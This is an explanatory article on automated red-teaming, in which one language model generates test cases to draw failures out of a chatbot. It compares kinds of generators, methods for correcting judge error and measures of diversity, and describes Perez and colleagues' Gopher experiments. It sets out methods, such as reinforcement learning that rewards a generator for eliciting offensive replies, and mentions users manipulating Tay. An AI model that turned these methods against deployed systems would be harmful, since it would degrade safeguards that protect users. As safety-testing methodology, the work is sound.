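# Automated red-teaming: how test-case generators differ in diversity and in the failures they elicit

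## What a test-case generator is, and what it can be asked to do

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to find failures in another. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the attacker to expose weaknesses in the defenses. Before a chatbot is released to the public, testers send it messages that might draw out an insult, a stranger's phone number or bad medical advice. People can write these messages by hand, but in automated red-teaming a language model writes them.

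The procedure has three parts. The generator is the model that writes the test cases, which may be single messages or the user's whole side of a conversation. The target is the chatbot under test, which replies to them. The judge decides whether each reply is a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran these in a loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, an existing chatbot made by putting a handwritten prompt before the conversation in Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher was also the generator, and the judge was a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language. One generated question asked which superpower the chatbot would pick, and why. The chatbot picked invisibility, saying that being able to spy on people is always useful. The question isn't hostile, but the judge flagged nearly half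 of the replies that mentioned invisibility.

A judge can be as simple as a few lines of code that detect leaked social security numbers by their pattern of digits. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as anything that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 0 or 1, which covers human raters, text matching and language models that grade. The judge's mistakes carry over into any count of failures. The loop also extends to whole conversations, in which the generator reads everything so far and writes the next user message, and the target answers again.

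Handwritten tests came first, but they take a lot of work to produce and can miss failures their writers didn't think of. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez and colleagues generated half a million test questions and compared them with 2,598 conversation openers written by paid adversaries. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says manual work still takes skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, and does not scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that someone who builds a test for a harm must first know which harm to measure, and more staff would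 not fix that problem.

Before 2022, some other automated methods searched for character strings that broke a model, and often found gibberish that no user would type. A language model writes fluent text, so its test cases could have come from a person. They may still differ from what people actually send, and how much that matters depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### Discovery and estimation

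Discovery means searching for any input that makes the target fail. Estimation means measuring how often, and in what ways, the target will fail with real users. Developers usually want both, and OpenAI describes the two goals as "intertwined" in the industry's pre-release tests.

Engineers who test vehicles and other machines under software control had already separated them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the search falsification and the measurement failure probability estimation, and gives a formula for each. Both carry over to chatbots with small changes. Let $x$ be a test case, let $y$ be a reply that the target produces with probability $p_t(y \mid x)$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge marks the reply as a failure and 0 otherwise. Discovery is then the problem

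$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } r(x,y)=1, \qquad y \sim p_t(y \mid x).$$

Any such $x$ will do. How likely a real user is to type it plays no part.

Estimation needs one more ingredient, the distribution $D$ of messages that real users send. Write $q(x)$ for the chance that the target fails on message $x$. The failure rate that users will meet is an average over $D$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[q(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,q(x).$$

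For the mix of failures, one takes the same average separately for each type.

A generator has its own distribution over messages, $g(x)$, and what a tester observes is the generator's elicitation rate, $\sum_x g(x)\,q(x)$. It misses the true rate by

$$\sum_x \big(g(x) - D(x)\big)\,q(x).$$

The error is zero if the generator writes exactly as users do. It can also be small if the generator differs from users only in ways unrelated to failure, such as making fewer typos when the target handles typos well. The error is large when the generator concentrates on messages that break the target, as testers looking for failures want it to.

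Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 100,000 real messages to a chatbot divide as follows.

| Kind of message | Messages | Chance of failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 89,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 |
| Complaints about an earlier answer | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| "What would you do if there were no rules?" | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 |

Users meet 340 failures per 100,000 messages, a rate of 0.34%, and well over half of those failures follow complaints. A generator that writes only no-rules questions would find a failure within its first few attempts and have an elicitation rate of 50%, about 150 times the rate users meet, but it would never find the failures that follow complaints. If the developer fully fixed the no-rules weakness, the elicitation rate would drop from 50% to zero, while the rate users meet would drop from 0.34% to 0.29%.

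A generator that imitates users perfectly has the opposite problem. In 1,000 messages it will cause three or four failures, which gives a rough but unbiased estimate of the failure rate. There is about a 60% chance that none of those failures comes from a no-rules question, so the test would probably miss the target's worst weakness.

Search methods typically concentrate on one weakness, as in this example. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) names this as the main drawback of falsification, which tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest unexplored. In principle, a tester can correct for the skew through importance sampling, which weights each observed failure by $D(x)/g(x)$ so that messages the generator overproduces count for less. This requires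 a value for $D(x)$ and a generator that at least occasionally writes every kind of message on which users encounter failures, because weighting cannot account for kinds that the generator never produces.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues roughly that estimation makes separate discovery unnecessary, because estimating the whole distribution of failures also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. This works when engineers can state how likely each input is, but nobody can write down $D$ for a chatbot. The closest substitute is the log of past conversations, which OpenAI says labs usually cannot share with outside researchers because the conversations are private.

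Even logs of real conversations are unlikely to reveal rare failures. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model writing the next reply, so the user's messages are real and no generator is needed. It does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so someone still has to search for it deliberately.

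Failure rates are harder to interpret when the test prompts were chosen because they cause failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, describe such prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Chouldechova and colleagues make the more general point that red-teaming used to produce qualitative findings, such as a weakness and an example of it, but increasingly produces success rates. A rate is an estimate of something only if the tester has specified what counts as success, which distribution the inputs come from and the conditions of the test. If one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, those figures describe two sets of attacks on one occasion. The claim that the first method is better in general needs further support. The specified distribution need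 not be that of ordinary users. A developer worried about determined attackers may want the rate those attackers would achieve, as long as nobody reads it as the rate for everyone.

If no test case causes a failure, Perez and colleagues take that as evidence of low risk on the distribution they tested. They also warn that a failure seen in only a few generated cases may be more common in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes two options for developers: they can sample past queries, assuming that future ones will resemble them, or optimise for failures and accept a different gap between test queries and those seen in use.

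Realistic test cases can also help uncover unknown failures. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures emerge only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A generator that writes as users do might reproduce the situations that trigger them, while one aimed at known harms may never do so.

### Training and sampling

What a generator writes depends on how its developers trained it, and a handful of terms cover most of what matters.

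A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield thousands of different test cases. Testers often exclude very unlikely tokens, which can spoil the text. Perez and colleagues drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

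Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. A model at this stage continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

In assistant training, developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further to give helpful, thorough and well-organised replies. The names of the resulting models often end in "Instruct".

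Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a chosen set of examples and raises the probability of the text in them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, a study of simulated users for a mental health chatbot, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(u \mid h, c)],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the simulator, $u$ is the message that a real user wrote, $h$ is the conversation up to that point and $c$ is background on the user. The method is the same whatever the examples are, so "fine-tuned" on its own tells a reader very little. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned one of their generators on machine-written questions that had already caused failures, which made it better at causing failures and taught it nothing about users.

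In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of the model's outputs a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The highest-scoring outputs can crowd out the rest, which is known as mode collapse. Fine-tuning can also cause it, when common phrasings in the examples push out rare ones. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to limit mode collapse is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point.

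### Four kinds of generator

The simplest generator is a pretrained model with a short prompt. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the line "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the numeral 1, and the model continued the list. They kept outputs that contained a question mark and cut everything after it. Rewording the line to mention phone numbers produced questions about phone numbers, and finding a prompt that worked usually took a few minutes of reading samples and adjusting. In a variant, they added five earlier test cases to the list, favoring ones that had caused failures, and the model wrote more like them. The model generates whatever its pretraining text makes likely after such a prompt. The basic version doesn't select for failures or fit its output to what chatbot users send.

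A prompted assistant is a model that has been trained as an assistant and is then instructed to play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, call this the predominant approach in earlier work on simulated users. It is convenient because any commercial chatbot can do it. They prompted the model to spread its request over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos. However, the model may still behave like an assistant despite the instruction. In the paper's opening example, two simulators bring the same coding problem to the same assistant. GPT-4o, playing the user, states the problem plainly, and the assistant solves it. A simulator trained on real users' messages describes the problem correctly but in a roundabout way, and the assistant fails.

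A generator rewarded for failures is trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge providing the score. Perez and colleagues used a reward that rises with the judge's estimate of how likely the reply is to be offensive. In the notation above, training increases $\sum_x g(x)\,q(x)$, the elicitation rate. Without the KL penalty, this sum is largest when $g$ puts all its probability on the single message with the highest $q(x)$. The objective therefore favors mode collapse, and another term is needed to limit it. The KL penalty does this by keeping the generator close to its starting model, but it does not bring that model any closer to $D$. This kind of generator is built for discovery, and a high elicitation rate is a sign that its training worked.

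A fine-tuned simulator learns from real users' messages. Naous and colleagues took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and trained a model to produce the user's turns rather than the chatbot's. A conversation with $K$ user turns gave $K+1$ training examples, with the extra one teaching the model when to end the conversation. Each example also included a short summary of what the user wanted, because without one researchers could not later steer the simulator towards a task. The summary had to be vague, since the simulator merely repeated a fully detailed one. Zhu and colleagues used sessions from Ash, a mental health support chatbot, and supplied the user's profile and summaries of earlier sessions as background.

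Of these four, only the fine-tuned simulator is trained to match $D$, because its loss is lowest when it gives each message the probability that users give it. That $D$ describes only the people in the training data, so a simulator that matches WildChat's users perfectly could still be a poor guide to people who seek help with depression. The kinds can also be combined. After fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues trained their simulator further against a second model that classifies sessions as simulated or real. This further training rewards realism and does not use the judge of failures.

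### The word "base"

In most writing on language models, a base model is a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant. Naous and colleagues use the term this way, and their simulators start from models such as Llama3-8b-Base. Perez and colleagues call this kind of model a "pretrained LM".

Zhu and colleagues use "base" differently, and in two ways. Their "zero-shot base models" are GPT-4o, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All three are prompted models that have already had assistant training, and they are "base" only in that the researchers did not fine-tune them on users' messages. "UserSim-160K-base" is a fine-tuned simulator, made by supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 160,000 sessions, before the further rounds of training for realism. The paper also calls Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a "pre-trained foundation model", which is true in the sense that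 every assistant has been through pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues find that their zero-shot base models play unrealistically compliant users. The study did not test a base model in the usual sense of a pretrained model, so this finding is not evidence against using pretrained models as generators.

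## How failures are counted and diversity is measured

A generator's elicitation rate, which much of the literature calls the attack success rate, is the number of failures the judge marks divided by the number of test cases. The judge makes mistakes, and two papers can use the same name for quite different counts.

### Judge error

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly marks as failures. (Many papers report specificity instead, which is $1-f$.) If the target truly fails on a share $r$ of the test cases, the rate a tester observes is, on average,

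$$r_{\text{obs}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 3%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 test cases, 300 cause a failure, and the judge flags 270 of them. It also flags 97 of the 9,700 acceptable replies. The tester therefore counts 367 failures, a rate of 3.7%, but about a quarter of them are false alarms.

Suppose a second generator causes as many real failures but writes offensive questions. A classifier can mistake a polite refusal for an offensive reply if the refusal repeats a slur from the question, so the false-alarm rate might rise to 4%. The classifier then flags 388 acceptable replies along with the 270 real failures, and the observed rate is 6.6%. The second generator looks nearly twice as effective as the first, but well over half of its recorded failures are false.

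These numbers are invented, but judges do err more on some material than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models. They also suspect that prompts containing nonsense strings cause targets to give garbled replies, which common judges count as successes. A judge can have good overall accuracy and still make such uneven errors. In their worked example, two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed failure rates are 60% and 46%. That happens if the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-alarm rate on the first target, and 76% and 16% on the second.

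False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, because there are so many acceptable replies to misjudge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel. Written for failures, it is

$$r^* = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}.$$

The judge overstates the failure rate when the true failure rate is below $r^*$ and understates it when the true rate is above $r^*$. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, $r^*$ is about 9%, and a target that never fails would still have a measured failure rate of 1%.

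A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can undo the distortion by solving the first equation for $r$:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. To find $s$ and $f$, people label a sample of replies and the tester compares the judge's marks with theirs. The sample has to be fairly large. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, about 200 labelled examples give a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 3%. Their variance formula implies that when failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from $f$. In the 3% example, estimating the true rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 450 replies that people had labelled acceptable, even with an unlimited number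 of test cases.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when $s - f$ is small, since the formula divides by that difference. It adds that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them. The assumption is just as risky across generators. If the tester measured $f$ as 1% on the first generator above and applied it to the second, the corrected rate would be 6.3% when the true rate is 3%, so each generator needs its own labelled sample. Error rates can also vary between items in one set of test cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if the riskier items are also harder to judge, error rates from a convenience sample will give the wrong correction.

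*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out customers' transactions, measured a sensitivity of about 0.2. It concludes that a judged failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. A judge that never flags anything would report 0% for every target.

### When two rates are comparable

Even with a perfect judge, some pairs of rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that two rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

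Published comparisons break the first condition surprisingly easily. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which a new method scored 89% and an established rival 31%. The new method drew 392 replies for each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

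$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of tries. In a test of repetition alone, a Llama 2 chat model received each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged a successful attack. An earlier study used the same requests but a different judge, and reported 31% for a single try.

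Counting failures per conversation raises the same problem. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being a failure, about 18% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one. A generator scored per conversation will therefore look far more effective than one scored per reply.

The second condition concerns what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had filed as forbidden political activity. They found one request that would clearly break the provider's policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about the target's safety, even if the judge accurately detects when the target answered.

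A fair comparison of two generators requires the same target with the same settings, an equal number of tries per test case, one written definition of failure, and a separate check of the judge on each generator's cases. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each attack method and each target, and note that studies rarely report it by target.

### Measures of wording

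Diversity has no single definition, and researchers have proposed dozens of measures. The oldest ones pool all the test cases and count words. Let the pooled text have $N$ words, of which $V$ are different, and let $p(w)$ be the share of the $N$ words that are the word $w$. Then

$$\text{type-token ratio} = \frac{V}{N}, \qquad \text{word entropy} = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

$$\text{distinct bigrams} = \frac{\text{number of different two-word sequences}}{\text{number of two-word sequences}}.$$

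Higher values of the type-token ratio, word entropy and distinct bigrams all mean more variety. The type-token ratio falls with every repeated word, whether the repetition comes from one word or many. Word entropy, measured in bits, reflects how evenly the words are used but ignores their order. Distinct bigrams capture some word order and stock phrases. All three measures treat synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" as unrelated.

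Other measures compare the test cases with one another. Pairwise Jaccard overlap takes the sets of words $A$ and $B$ in two questions and divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The tester computes the Jaccard overlap for each pair of questions, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The tester then averages this over all pairs, and a low average means high diversity. Jaccard overlap ignores repetition within a question and gives "the" the same weight as "overdose".

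Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts. For each length $n$, usually from one word to four, BLEU finds the share $p_n$ of the text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference. It takes the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies it by a penalty $b$ for texts shorter than their references:

$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

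Self-BLEU uses the other test cases as the references. For a set $X$ of $m$ test cases,

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(X) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}\big(x,\; X \setminus \{x\}\big).$$

A high Self-BLEU score means that the test cases repeat one another's phrases. The score depends heavily on $n$. In *Texygen* (2018), the toolkit that introduced Self-BLEU, the same model scores 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with sequences of up to five. The score also depends on the code. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports finding no standard implementation and very different versions in different papers. The original code may include each sentence among its own references, which would raise scores. Self-BLEU values from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same code.

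Length distorts many of these measures. A writer's vocabulary is limited, so the longer a text is, the more of it is repetition. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, show this by comparing news articles, which averaged 452 words, with their first three sentences, which averaged 76. They used the compression ratio, which is the size of the pooled text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses well and scores high. The full articles scored 2.62 and their openings 2.37. When Shaib and colleagues cut all texts to the same length, both scored 2.27.

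In their data, every measure in the type-token family correlated strongly with length, while Self-BLEU correlated only weakly. They conclude that scores are not meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, and that papers should report length next to diversity. Red-teaming generators differ in how much they write, and one that writes eight-word questions will score higher on the type-token ratio than one that writes whole paragraphs, whatever their topics. The number of test cases has a similar effect, since a larger pool repeats more words and gives Self-BLEU more references to match. Cutting texts to equal length and drawing equal numbers of them removes most of the problem, but any text after the cut goes unmeasured.

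### Measures of meaning

To compare topics, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, with texts of similar meaning getting similar lists. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of test case $x$, the cosine similarity of two cases is

$$\cos(x,x') = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two test cases' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Diversity is usually measured by averaging this similarity over all pairs of test cases, and a lower average means more diversity. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for its generated test cases.

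Mean pairwise similarity changes little when an already varied set becomes more varied. If a large set is split evenly among $k$ topics, with similarity 1 within a topic and 0 between topics, two random cases share a topic with probability $1/k$, so the mean similarity is about $1/k$. Doubling the number of topics from 10 to 20 lowers the mean only from 0.10 to 0.05.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer a measure without this weakness. They borrow from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Ten equally common species count as ten, and ten species of which one makes up nearly the whole population count as little more than one. To get the Vendi score of $n$ test cases, one fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, divides it by $n$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These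 are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

It is 1 if all the cases are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. In the example with $k$ topics it is exactly $k$, so it doubles from 10 to 20.

The quality of the Vendi score depends on the similarity function the user chooses. If that function is Jaccard overlap, the score becomes another measure of wording. The score also combines the number of topics with how evenly the set covers them, so a low score can mean either that there are few topics or that one dominates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that give rare items more or less weight, matching a family of measures ecologists already use for species.

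Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into three properties: variety (how many groups the data contain), balance (how evenly the items are spread across the groups) and disparity (how different the groups are). They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets, changing one property at a time, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph Entropy did best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect, and the measures performed worse on real text than on artificial data points.

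### Two sets of four questions

A small example shows how far measures of wording and meaning can diverge. The first set asks one question in four ways:

- What is the best cure for headaches?
- How can I stop my head hurting?
- Any tips to ease these throbbing temples?
- Would anything you know relieve cranial pain?

The second set fills one template with four topics:

- Can you give me advice about headaches?
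- Can you give me advice about mortgages?
- Can you give me advice about divorce?
- Can you give me advice about gardening?

Every question has seven words, so length does not affect the scores. No word appears twice in the paraphrase set, so it gets perfect scores on wording. The template set has 28 words but only 10 different ones. Any two of its questions share six of the eight words that appear in either, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.75. Six of each question's seven words recur in the other questions, as do five of its six two-word sequences, four of its five three-word sequences and three of its four four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 3/7, and its fourth root, 0.81, is the Self-BLEU score.

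The embedding scores depend on the model. Suppose that it gives any two paraphrases a similarity of 0.9 and any two template questions 0.3.

| Measure | Paraphrases | Template | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 1.00 | 0.36 | Paraphrases |
| Word entropy (bits) | 4.81 | 3.09 | Paraphrases |
| Distinct bigrams | 1.00 | 0.38 | Paraphrases |
| Mean Jaccard overlap (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 0.75 | Paraphrases |
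| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 0.81 | Paraphrases |
| Mean cosine similarity (lower is more diverse) | 0.9 | 0.3 | Template |
| Vendi score, from cosine similarity | 1.4 | 3.6 | Template |

The better test set depends on why the target fails. If it gives bad financial advice, only the template set will reveal that. If it handles formal questions well but misreads colloquial ones, the paraphrases are more likely to reveal the failure. A real embedding model may respond to the shared template and give the template questions a similarity above 0.3, which would narrow the gap between the two sets.

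### Tests against human judgement

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested a version of this example. They asked paid workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different in content as possible, and then to pick one and rephrase it five times without changing its meaning. All the sets varied in wording, but only half varied in content. Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks (ending a story, replying to a comment and completing a three-word opening) and checked how well different measures separated the two halves. Ten other workers also rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

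| Correlation with diversity of content | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings came much closer to the human ratings than word sequences did, but still fell short of them. When Tevet and Berant instead varied the temperature of a language model, distinct word sequences correlated best with temperature, at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They infer that temperature mostly changes wording and has little effect on content. An increase in distinct bigrams after raising a generator's temperature is therefore weak evidence that it covers more topics.

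Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for diversity. In pilot tests, people rated a varied set as less diverse if its sentences were bad, and they had trouble judging more than ten responses at once. They also struggled to rate wording separately from content. Red-teaming produces thousands of questions on open-ended topics, so results from sets of five responses to one prompt apply to it only by analogy.

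Shaib and colleagues scored news summaries by six language models and examined how diversity measures correlated with one another. They say explicitly that they did not test the measures against human judgement. The compression ratio agreed closely with most measures based on word counts, so reporting several of those adds little. Self-BLEU and a count of long phrases that recur across texts provided different information. BERTScore, a similarity score built on embeddings, barely differed between human and machine writing. This result is in tension with Tevet and Berant's support for embeddings, although BERTScore was also one of the weaker embedding methods in their test. An embedding measure needs to be checked on the kind of text being studied before anyone relies on it.

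*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found measures of content more reliable than measures of form, but it warns that a random collection of sentences can score as highly diverse on both. A generator that writes unrelated nonsense would do well on every measure in this section, so a diversity score is of little use without a check on the quality of the test cases.

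### Diversity of failures

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) computes Self-BLEU and embedding distances only over test cases whose replies score above a toxicity threshold. Varied questions that don't elicit such replies therefore don't count towards diversity. Generators usually produce different numbers of successful cases, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

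Measuring the variety of the questions doesn't show how many different faults the target has, which is what a developer mostly wants to know. A hundred questions on a hundred topics may all trigger the same fault. Hong and colleagues make the related point that a small set of very different test cases can still leave out most of the prompts that would cause failures.

The direct approach is to sort the failures into types and count the types. Suppose generator A causes one type of failure in 40% of its test cases, and generator B causes ten types in 0.37% each, for a total of 3.7%. If $p_k$ is the chance that a test case causes failure type $k$, the number of types a tester can expect to find in $n$ cases is

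$$\sum_k \big[1 - (1-p_k)^n\big].$$

In 1,000 cases, A finds about 400 failures, all of one type. B finds about 37, but these cover nearly all ten types, since the chance of missing any given type is only about 2.5%. A's elicitation rate is more than ten times higher, but the developer learns almost nothing new from A after its first few successes. After only 100 cases, B has already found about three types, compared with A's one.

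Judge error distorts a count of failure types more than it distorts a failure rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten of B's 1,000 cases would be wrongly recorded as failures, and each could be counted as a new type. Ten extra failures would hardly change A's total of 400. B has few recorded failures, so a person can read them all and remove the false ones.

For discovery, a plain count of failure types is a better measure than the ecologists' effective number, because finding one weakness very often harms the search only by using up test cases. The effective number gives sensible scores for A and B, which are 1 and 10. But a generator C that causes A's failure in 40% of cases, and each of B's ten types in 0.37%, would score only 1.6. C finds everything that A and B find, but a single type makes up over 90% of its failures.

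The number of failure types depends on how finely they are divided. Insults about age and insults about weight could count as one type or two. Padmakumar and colleagues list the failures they are looking for in advance and report a separate success rate for each, partly because a generator trained against a broad safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other failures. A fixed list makes generators easy to compare but leaves out any failure that nobody thought to include. Clustering replies by their embeddings can reveal unlisted failures, but the number of types then depends on the clustering settings.

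### Maximum and matched diversity

More diverse test cases generally help discover failures, as long as they still cause them. But diversity can make a test set worse at estimating how often users will encounter failures, because real users ask the same few things repeatedly. To predict their experience, the test set needs about as much repetition as their requests have.

In the invented chatbot traffic from the previous section, about 90% of messages were everyday requests and 10% were complaints, with a few no-rules questions. The effective number of kinds is 1.4. A generator built for maximum diversity would write each of the three kinds a third of the time and score 3.0. Its elicitation rate would be the plain average of their chances of failure,

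$$\frac{0.001 + 0.02 + 0.5}{3} \approx 17\%,$$

about 50 times the 0.34% that users meet.

A generator can also match the diversity score of real traffic and still give the wrong failure rate. If it swapped the shares of everyday requests and complaints, its effective number would still be 1.4, but its elicitation rate would be 1.9%, more than five times the real rate. Self-BLEU, the type-token ratio and the Vendi score all have this limitation because they describe one set of messages without comparing it to another. A simulated user and real users with the same Vendi score are equally varied but may be talking about entirely different things.

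Friedman and Dieng separate such measures from reference-based ones, which need a sample of real data. Some reference-based measures report precision, the share of generated items that resemble something in the real sample, and recall, the share of the real sample that the generated items cover. A generator that produces only one ordinary request has high precision and low recall, while one that covers everything users write but adds many requests they would never write has high recall and low precision. Estimation needs high precision, high recall and requests in the right proportions.

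Perplexity is another reference-based measure. It is low when a model assigns high probability to real text that it did not see in training. Tevet and Berant note that it partly reflects diversity, since a model that can only say "I don't know" has infinite perplexity on any other real text. But a model that picks every word at random is maximally diverse and also has very high perplexity. The score therefore penalises too much variety as well as too little, which is useful for evaluating a simulator of users. However, it measures the messages and not the failures they cause. To forecast failures, a developer also has to compare the mix of failure types with the mix that real users meet, for instance by KL divergence, and that requires a record of real failures.

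## Experiments with a pretrained model as the generator

Much of the later work on automated red-teaming builds on the experiments of Perez and colleagues, who measured both the diversity of test cases and the failures they elicited. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter pretrained model, as both generator and target, with a separate prompt for each. For the judge, they fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD), a collection of conversations in which paid workers try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. A reply counted as a failure if the judge assigned it at least a 50% probability of being offensive. The judge classified 84.5% of the messages in BAD correctly.

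### The four methods

Zero-shot generation needs only the prompt "List of questions to ask someone". Perez and colleagues sampled 500,000 different questions this way, collected the chatbot's replies and scored them with the judge. Their other three methods learn from those scores.

Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of the zero-shot questions to the list, with a bias towards ones that worked. If $\hat r$ is the judge's probability that the reply to question $x$ was offensive, then

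$$P(\text{draw } x) \propto e^{\hat r/T}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

A question that scored 0.9 is about 3,000 ($e^{8}$) times as likely to enter the list as one that scored 0.1. Suppose that 4 in every 100 questions scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1. More than 99% of the examples would then be questions that scored 0.9, compared with fewer than 10% at $T = 1$. The model's parameters never change, so only the examples steer what it generates.

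Supervised fine-tuning changes the questions the generator writes. Perez and colleagues took the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, trained the generator on 90% of them and kept the rest to check its progress. They made only one pass through the examples because more would have made the questions less varied.

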